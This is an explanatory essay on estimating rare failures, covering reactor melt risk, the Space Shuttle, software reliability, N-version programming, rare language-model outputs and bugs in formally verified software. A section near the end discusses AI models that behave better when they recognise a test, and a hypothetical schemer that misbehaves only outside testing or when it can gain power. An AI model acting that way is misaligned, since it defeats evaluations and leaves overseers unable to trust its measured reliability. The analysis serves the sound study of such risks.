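WASH-1400's main estimate was probably several times too low for the world's reactors, but its upper bound was about right. That is a respectable result for an accident nobody had seen, and much better than General Electric's estimate of one in a million. Science Applications thought WASH-1400 was 12 times too pessimistic, which would imply one melt in 240,000 reactor-years. That is hard to reconcile with the worldwide record, but Science Applications had the American plants in mind, and the record of those plants is too short to settle the matter.

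Whether Fukushima should count as one accident or three depends on the calculation. Raju argues that the three reactors should count separately, since each contributed its own operating time to the total. This is right for an average rate per reactor. But the usual formula for the chance of so many accidents assumes that they are independent, and one tsunami caused all three. Counting them separately in that formula makes the evidence against a low estimate of the accident rate look stronger than it is.

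### Newer reactors and safety improvements

Raju was mainly interested in newer designs, for which manufacturers calculate far lower risks. The French company Areva estimated about one melt per 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse estimated about one per two million for its AP1000. If Areva's rate had applied to all reactors, the expected number of melts in the entire record would be about 0.01. Even counting Fukushima only once, Raju calculates a probability of about 3 in 10^18 that the true rate is that low.

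None of the eight reactors was an EPR or an AP1000, and safety may have improved, so Raju repeated the calculation with an accident rate that falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability rose to about one in 10^11, which is still negligible. But Raju assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50, and Areva's figure is over 500 times lower than the historical average. The assumption therefore rules out most of the claimed improvement before the accident data are considered. Raju points out that readers can choose a different limit.

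He treats differences between countries similarly. If one country's reactors seem to be ten times as safe as the rest, each reactor-year elsewhere counts as ten when estimating that country's risk. Areva's figure is still very improbable, but again only if we can trust the factor of ten.

Researchers also disagree about how much the industry has learned. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on which list they used. Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich analysed more than 200 nuclear accidents, including many smaller ones, and found that accidents had become much less frequent. They attributed this to fewer moderate-to-large accidents, but warned that another disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima might come sooner than the public realises. Ten years without a melt would not settle the question, because 440 reactors would have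 about a 30% chance of achieving that even at Rose and Sweeting's rate.

Possible omissions are another reason to doubt the manufacturers' figures, even though the historical record does not show that the new designs are as dangerous as the old ones. The lower the calculated risk, the larger the proportional error from leaving a cause out. Suppose an assessment omits causes that would produce one melt in 10,000 reactor-years. Including them would triple an estimate of one in 20,000 and make Areva's estimate about 140 times higher.

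The calculation can be biased even when the list of causes is complete. A common method multiplies the frequency of initiating events, such as burst pipes, by the long-run probability that the safety systems are unavailable. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) shows that this makes the estimate too optimistic, because the share of initiating events that lead to core damage can differ from that probability. For example, a pump may be working when a pipe bursts and fail an hour later.

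### The Space Shuttle

Estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew differed by a factor of a thousand. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at roughly one in 100 flights, while managers put it at one in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

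The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. At the engineers' estimate of one loss in 100 flights, the chance of at least two losses was 39%. At the managers' estimate of one in 100,000, it was less than one in a million. This comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because Feynman collected the estimates after the first loss, when the engineers may have become more pessimistic. The 110 flights after *Challenger* are a fairer test. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 67% at the engineers' rate and 0.1% at the managers'. The loss of *Columbia* is therefore still strong evidence against the managers' figure, even though NASA had made the Shuttle safer by then.

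An average over all the flights doesn't show how the risk changed. Hamlin (2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct the risk at important points in the programme, starting with the first flight. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell sharply only after events such as the two losses had made those causes obvious. At times it rose, for instance when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. By the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

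So the early flights were considerably more dangerous than the later ones, and the engineers' estimate of one in 100 was probably too optimistic for them. Their safe return was weak evidence of low risk, because even if the risk had been one in 25 per flight, there would have been a 38% chance of the first 24 all succeeding.

The model already included what NASA had learned from both accidents, so the reconstruction is not an independent test of risk assessment. But it is evidence against the assumption, also used in Raju's exponential model, that safety improves steadily with experience. The Shuttle became safer when people found the main causes of risk and fixed them. Hamlin recommends that new programmes use risk assessment to do this from the beginning, which depends more on ranking the causes well than on estimating the total risk accurately.

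### Applying the method to AI

Several groups have recently tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says this is difficult partly because AI systems adapt to new contexts and their internal workings are hard to understand. Its framework guides assessors through possible hazards and the steps from each hazard to harm, and produces broad bands of risk rather than exact probabilities.

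The main difficulty is getting the numbers. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), nuclear assessors use historical data, component tests and expert judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes three similar sources for AI: tests of what models can do, records of past incidents, and expert estimates. But testing an AI model is quite different from testing a pump, because the test can show that the model is able to write malicious software but not how often someone will use it to do so. Incident records rarely show how much AI contributed.

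Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray and colleagues that estimates how often an attack begins, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage the attack would do. In a set of models of cyberattacks, researchers took scores from two tests of hacking ability and asked experts how those scores would change the probabilities of real attacks. Language models simulated some of the experts. Jackson and colleagues find this promising because qualified people are scarce, but they warn that using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is circular. Whether a person or a language model estimates the probability from a test score, the result is a judgement, not a measurement.

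Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all AI systems can perform each one. If the abilities are independent, one system in 32 can complete the attack, but if the same half can perform every step, half of all systems can. As with the pumps, assuming independence makes the combined event look too rare. But allowing for dependence takes much more data, since ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be connected.

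The workshop participants thought many current methods might give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the scenarios. That would make the methods more useful for choosing between safety measures than for certifying that a system is safe. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models and checking whether they rank the same measures as most helpful, even if their estimates of total damage differ. The history of WASH-1400 gives some support for relying on rankings. But if all the models use the same test scores and experts, they can all be wrong in the same way, just as separately written versions of a program can fail on the same input.

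There are also no catastrophes to check the results against. Analysts can vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer, and they can check parts of a model separately. These checks can show that an estimate is fragile, but an estimate that passes them may still be wrong. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system are especially hard to cover because they have no precedent.

Fault trees can still help with such scenarios if used cautiously. Google DeepMind's three necessary factors for deceptive alignment form an "and" gate. If the factors were independent and had probabilities of 50%, 50% and 2%, the probability of all three would be 0.5%. Without independence, it would still be at most 2%, the probability of the least likely factor.

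## Software that has never failed, and versions that fail together

Reactor engineers could start from records of how often pumps and valves fail. Software has no equivalent records, because programs don't wear out. A fault in a program is there from the beginning, and the program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the fault. Failure is a matter of chance only because nobody knows in advance which inputs those are or when they will arrive. Engineers can estimate a failure rate by running the program on inputs like those it will receive in use. For the most critical programs, though, they hope to see no failures, and they then have to decide what they can conclude from seeing none.

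### Estimates from a clean record

Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To update a prior over λ after T hours without a failure, we multiply the prior weight of each rate by this factor and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

A uniform prior treats all failure rates λ as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the probability density is T·e^(−λT), which has a mean of 1/T. The *Jeffreys prior*, another standard choice, is proportional to 1/√λ and so gives more weight to low rates. Its updated mean is 0.5/T. Both belong to the family of priors proportional to λ^(a−1)·e^(−bλ), which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The updated mean for this family is a/(b + T). The uniform and Jeffreys priors both have b = 0, with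 a = 1 for the uniform and a = 1/2 for the Jeffreys.

An engineer may want an upper bound instead of a mean. If the failure rate were above ln(20)/T, or about 3/T, the program would have less than a 5% chance of running for T hours without failing, so 3/T is a 95% upper bound. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the uniform prior gives an expected rate of one failure per 1,000 hours, the Jeffreys prior gives one per 2,000, and the upper bound is one per 333.

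Ignorance alone is no reason to choose one of these priors over another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate, which may seem just as neutral, gives no usable answer when there are no failures, because the updated probabilities add up to infinity. Still, the uniform and Jeffreys estimates differ only by a factor of two, and both fall in proportion to 1/T.

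With the uniform prior, the chance of a further t hours without failure is T/(T + t). A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. (The Jeffreys prior gives 71%.)

Someone who expects much more than this must have expected it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. One prior that supports this conclusion already put the chance at 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

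### One failure in a billion hours

The most commonly quoted target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. The software is also only one of many critical systems on board.

With a uniform prior, an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours requires a billion hours without a failure, or 114,000 years. A 95% upper bound at the same rate requires three times as long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average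 of 114 years to produce the first failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach their target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

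A good record on earlier projects also adds little confidence. Suppose a development method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all n of its previous uses. Starting from a uniform prior on its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that it fails next time is still 1/12, or about 8%. This calculation also assumes that the new project belongs in the same class as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

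Testing works well for more modest targets. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when called on, so engineers measure its probability of failure per *demand*. According to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), 4,602 demands without a failure support 99% confidence that this probability is below one in 1,000. At the Sizewell B reactor in Britain, experts could not agree that the protection software met its original target of one in 10,000. Regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a safety review of the whole plant, and later testing supported that figure with high confidence.

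### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If engineers can't show that one program is reliable enough, they could have several teams write versions of it separately and combine the outputs by majority vote, which is called *N-version programming*. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two of them fail together. If they fail independently, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without assuming independence, they can say only that the hourly probability is between zero and about 1%.

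Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

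Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. The difference is more striking for larger groups.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected if independent | Inputs observed |
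|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

Eight versions failed together on each of two inputs. One program from California failed on 97 inputs, and one program from Virginia also failed on 94 of them. If the programs had failed independently, even one such coincidence would have been unlikely.

Voting still helped. Groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, about 17 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also find clear evidence that using several versions can be expected to bring some gain. But the gain can't be calculated by multiplying the individual failure rates, because that assumes the versions fail independently.

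### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming, and some of his former students argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They criticised the programs as small, poorly tested classroom work and said that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles had given different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said they found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. The critics had mostly counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Where the critics had published failure rates, their programs were not more reliable. In one experiment, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, although those inputs may have been unusually hard.

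The critics also considered their more detailed specifications an advantage. Knight and Leveson replied that a specification that prescribes the algorithms leaves programmers less room to differ. On the use of students, they noted that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made errors that coincided with those of someone with none.

A replication is stronger evidence than any of these replies. Researchers led by NASA's Dave Eckhardt tested 20 programs that programmers at four universities had written using a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The programs again did not fail independently. The two experiments show that separate development cannot guarantee independence. They don't give a rate of shared failures for industrial software, because both used small programs written at universities, and Knight and Leveson limited their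 conclusion to the problem they had studied.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the values.

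Versions can fail together even when nothing passes between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer writes a version that fails on input x. Averaging over inputs, a single version fails with probability E[θ]. Two separately written versions both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the answer for independent failures. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

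Suppose one input in 1,000 is tricky and half of all programmers get it wrong, while nobody gets the others wrong. A version then fails on one input in 2,000. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together on one input in four million, but they actually do so on one in 4,000. When the first version fails, the input must be tricky, so the second has an even chance of failing too.

Small changes in how people develop the versions probably won't prevent shared failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause them.

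Testing also cannot establish that very reliable programs fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli note that if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no shared failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of shared failures by a factor of about a thousand.

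Interest in the method has revived because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If the same model writes them all, they may go wrong in the same places, so someone would have to measure again how often they fail together.

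### The worst prior that fits

An assessor often has some evidence about a program besides tests, such as its simple design, but not enough to justify a complete prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts with the few beliefs the assessor can defend and considers every prior consistent with them. It then uses the one least favorable to the claim being assessed.

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a program's probability of failure per demand is below 0.001, and can defend nothing more detailed. The worst case puts the 99% as high as it can go, at 0.001, and the remaining 1% at certain failure. The expected probability of failure is then

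0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

This is 11 times the figure that the assessor was 99% sure of. In general, if y is the claimed limit and x is the doubt about it, the bound is x + y − xy. The doubt usually accounts for most of the bound. Bishop and colleagues calculate that the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in a limit of 0.0001 to get an expected probability of 0.001.

The bound quickly becomes less severe as the program passes tests, because a program that always failed could not have passed even one. The worst case then puts the doubtful 1% at a failure rate that is high, but at which the program could still have passed the tests. After 100 demands without a failure, that rate is about one in 100. The table gives Bishop and colleagues' results for an assessor who starts 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. In the last column, the assessor also gives a 50%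 chance that the program has no faults.

| Demands without failure | Worst expected probability of failure | The same, with a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0028 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

In the middle column, the bound cannot fall below 0.0005 however many tests the program passes, because the worst prior puts no probability below that figure. The limit disappears if the prior gives some probability to the program being perfect. A formal proof that the program is correct might justify this, although verified programs can still contain bugs.

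Which prior is worst depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a general solution for the chance that a program handles its next m demands correctly. It allows for past failures as well as successes, and for beliefs about any number of ranges of failure probability. The worst prior for this claim puts all the probability assigned to each range at a single point.

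The assessor who was 99% sure of a failure probability of 0.001 shows why the claim matters. The lowest chance that the software survives the next 1,000 demands is 0.99 × 0.999^1000, or 36%. Someone who treated 0.01099 as the true failure probability would get 0.0016%. That mistake exaggerates the danger because it treats the 1% chance that the program always fails as a new 1% risk on every demand. Conservative results can still be too optimistic if the statistical model is wrong. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence between successive demands can have a significant effect.

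### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have applied conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles, where some targets remain too strict to verify in practice. For language models, recent work has tried to get more information from each test than whether the model passed or failed. A model's internal activity can show how close it came to an output it did not produce.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of the problem, which is to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) will be one particular token, given some distribution of inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small models,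 with one, two or four layers, because Wu and Hilton had already run these about four billion times for each kind of input to find the true probabilities. In that many runs, a one-in-a-billion token would have appeared only about four times.

*Importance sampling* methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then correct for how much the search changed each input's frequency. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as normal, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input that produces the token, so the estimate is zero.

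Wu and Hilton also introduced *quadratic logit decomposition*, which splits the model's internal activity on each input into a part that bears on the target token and a remainder. It pairs every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 recorded inputs yield a million combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they are not. This mostly makes rare outputs look too common, whereas the same assumption made failures look too rare for pumps and program versions.

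Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with many artificial patterns of activity, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth pass at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. The patterns come from a distribution that the researchers fitted to real activity and that assumes the coordinates are independent. Where the distribution fitted poorly at the extremes, some estimates were far too low.

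The new method had less overall bias than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better or about equally well when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates alike. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. The choice of score also affects how importance sampling compares. Importance sampling had the lower average errors in Wu and Hilton's results, but they had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

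A wrong token is also much simpler than a harmful act. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The method alters the model's internal activity to make such answers common, then reweights them to match the original model.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a small evaluation to far more queries. They estimate each evaluation query's probability of producing a bad output, then use the highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in the larger set. This can be informative even when the evaluation produces no bad outputs, because a query that would fail once in 1,000 attempts is more worrying than one that would fail once in a billion. The forecast depends on the evaluation queries resembling later ones, and on the trend in the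 highest probabilities continuing beyond the data.

### When a model can recognise a test

Bishop and colleagues' figure of 4,602 demands assumes that testers sample inputs with the same probabilities as in use and notice every failure. An ordinary program can't behave differently because somebody is testing it, but some AI models behave better when they notice a test, and a schemer would do so deliberately.

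Suppose a model passes three million tests, which gives a 95% upper bound of one failure in a million. If the model can recognise 1% of real requests as real, the tests give no evidence about how it handles those requests. It might fail on all of them, so its failure rate in use could be just over 1%. The upper bound on that rate is s + y − sy, where s is the share of requests it can recognise as real and y is the bound from testing. This has the same form as the worst-case bound before any tests, but further tests can lower only y.

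A clean record can even make it look slightly more probable that a model behaves well only in tests. Suppose we give a 90% chance that a model is reliable, 9% that it fails on one input in 100 whether or not it is being tested, and 1% that it behaves well only in tests. After 1,000 clean tests, the 9% falls almost to zero and the 1% rises to 1.1%. The odds that the model is reliable rather than well behaved only in tests are still 90 to 1.

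Estimates of rare outputs have the same limitation, since each applies to a stated set of inputs. If the model can recognise all of these as tests, the estimate covers only what it does in tests. Jones and colleagues suggest making the inputs more realistic by using past queries from real users or running a small trial release. But a model that misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity to gain power could pass the trial too.

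## Verified programs and the bugs that remain

A formal proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, while tests can only sample them. To prove that a sorting program works, someone first writes a *specification* stating that, for every possible list, the output is in order and has the same items as the input. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and another program, the *proof checker*, checks each step.

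### What a proof takes for granted

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. A common version finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* gives an informal proof that this works. Joshua Bloch used the same method in Java's standard library, where it ran for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bloch explained in 2006 that the sum can be too large for a Java integer and come out negative when the list has more than about a billion items. The proof was correct for ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but a computer's integers have one.

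Machine-checked proofs rest on assumptions too. The surrounding code must behave as the proof assumes, the checker must accept only valid proofs, and the compiler and hardware must carry out the program correctly. The specification must also describe what users need. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* discusses lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte gives back the original, which would also be true of a program that left all data unchanged.

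People who verify software therefore expect the remaining bugs to lie in these assumptions. This expectation follows largely from logic, because if the proof is valid and the program still violates its specification, at least one assumption must be false. But we can't deduce which assumption fails most often, or how many bugs to expect.

### Two searches for bugs in verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, a program that writes random programs in the language C. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Csmith avoids code whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so any disagreement meant at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid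 programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of these was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. Yang's team found six mistranslations in its front end, the part that first reads the C code, which the proof did not then cover. In one, CompCert got the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong because it treated the numbers as unsigned. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response.

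After that, Csmith found no mistranslations in CompCert's early 2011 development version in about six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019). CompCert also had none of the bugs that the team had found in the middle stages of every other compiler, where most optimisation happens. This is strong evidence that verified compiler code fails less often than unverified code, as expected, because the same random programs exposed bugs in CompCert's unverified parts and in its competitors. It does not give a failure rate for CompCert in ordinary use, since people don't write programs the way Csmith does.

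Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate to store data. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the *shim*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. Some bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

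None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Faria (2017) pointed out in a mailing list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the researchers had spent more than eight months searching specifically for protocol bugs. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, adds that a specification can guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether a request runs at most once.

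Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But the count depends on how long they searched, so we can't infer from it how many bugs the next verified system will have.

### What AI-assisted searches found

The lean-zip experiment tested the same expectation with an AI agent running the search. Its author first removed the theorems and documentation from the code to hide the verification from the agent, Claude. Claude then set up 16 *fuzzers*, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs. The fuzzers made about 106 million runs in roughly 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

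They did find that a 156-byte archive marked as containing an enormous file could crash the program. The same kind of archive also exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language of both the program and its proofs. (A runtime is the supporting code that every program in a language needs.) Both bugs were outside the proofs, which covered neither the part of the program that reads archives nor the runtime. But fuzzers mostly detect crashes and memory errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause either.

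A specification can be wrong without causing a crash. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that the specification in a verified cryptography library had computed a different function from the official US standard since August 2024. The developers had marked the relevant proof as accepted without checking it, so the mismatch went unnoticed. This account is one side of a dispute with Cryspen, the company behind the library. Reviewers for *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also found defects in specifications that AI agents had helped to produce, and in the published standards themselves.

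AI can also prove properties of code that people had only tested. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

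The proof checker was a less familiar source of trouble. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers for many years, then a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. In July, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved. Lean (2026) describes the fix. Later that month, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a separate checker that someone else wrote in another language.

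Lawrence Paulson argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, that such second checkers are not worth the effort. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main checker missed. Two days later, de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) gave some evidence in their favor. The false proof had relied on two unrelated bugs, one in Lean and one in Nanoda, and Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. With an AI model's help, Lean's developers then found several more mistakes in the official checker, and Nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, though it can fail on the same proof as the first, as happened in the Collatz case.

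The share of known bugs that falls under each assumption depends partly on where people have searched. Only two of Fonseca's 16 bugs were in verification tools, but a count made in Lean's checkers in the summer of 2026 would have given a very different split.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, applies the same expectation to the checker itself. Lean now includes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, reasons that any remaining bugs of this kind are most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, and recommends also running con-ron, a translation into the language Rust. Lean's runtime had indeed contained the memory error that Claude found. But the official checker verified con-leche's proof, and con-ron's correctness depends on that proof too. A mistake there could affect both, as a shared water supply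 can stop two pumps.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. That is too long for anyone to read in a day, but the proof could be checked without reading it all. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, had recently listed four questions to ask about such a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reported the answers the day after the release.

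| How a reader could be misled | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had vetted it |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves a different statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The checker accepts an invalid proof | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it |

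The checkers ran on an exported copy that contained no executable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere with them. Someone could also have hidden the conclusion in an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also reported that one checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them with a higher limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions, but a newer con-leche accepted all of it.

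The proof is correct, and the checks succeeded partly because the statement is so short. Leaving out a single condition can make a formal statement false. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. The meaning of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones.

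We have a base rate for one of these ways to be misled. A reader who assumed that the Lean code that came with an OpenAI theorem stated the paper's main theorem would have been wrong for about 38 of 290 theorems, or 13%. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did.

A formal proof also does not verify the written proof published alongside it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. A valid formal proof of the right statement still establishes the theorem, even if the written proof is wrong.

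A list of four questions can be nearly complete for a theorem because a theorem doesn't have to run on a computer. A verified program has to receive data, use memory and share a machine with other software, and each of these adds assumptions that someone may forget to list.

### Small inputs, simple faults and few factors

Most software has not been proved correct, so testers rely on expectations about what bugs are like. Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling language Alloy, proposed the *small scope hypothesis*, that most bugs show up on some small input. If so, testing every small input is better than testing a few large ones. For example, there are only 341 lists of up to four items if each item is one of four values. A sorting program that handles all of them correctly probably sorts longer lists correctly too.

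*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 failures that users had reported in five distributed systems. Three computers or fewer were enough to reproduce 98% of them, although such systems often run on hundreds. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) provides a more direct test, using 73 pieces of code with known memory errors from four operating systems for small devices. A tool that examines every input and execution up to a chosen size exposed 74% of the errors, and raising the limit exposed another 9%. So the original limit was enough to expose nearly nine-tenths of the errors that the method could find.

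Some of the apparent support comes from how people search for bugs. *Specula* (2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 systems. Model checking, which explores a system's possible states, found 200 of them, and 187 of those came from searches that tried all shorter sequences of steps before any longer one. If such a search runs out of time, it will have found the short failures and missed the long ones, however many of each there are. Bloch's bug needed about a billion items, far beyond any small scope.

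In 1978 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed the *coupling effect*, the idea that tests which catch all simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Testers rely on it when they judge a set of tests by making *mutants*, copies of the program with one small change, such as < in place of ≤, and counting how many the tests detect. Jeff Offutt found in 1992 that tests which caught all the single changes in some small programs also caught over 99% of the versions with two changes. But a programmer's real mistakes may be quite unlike these artificial changes.

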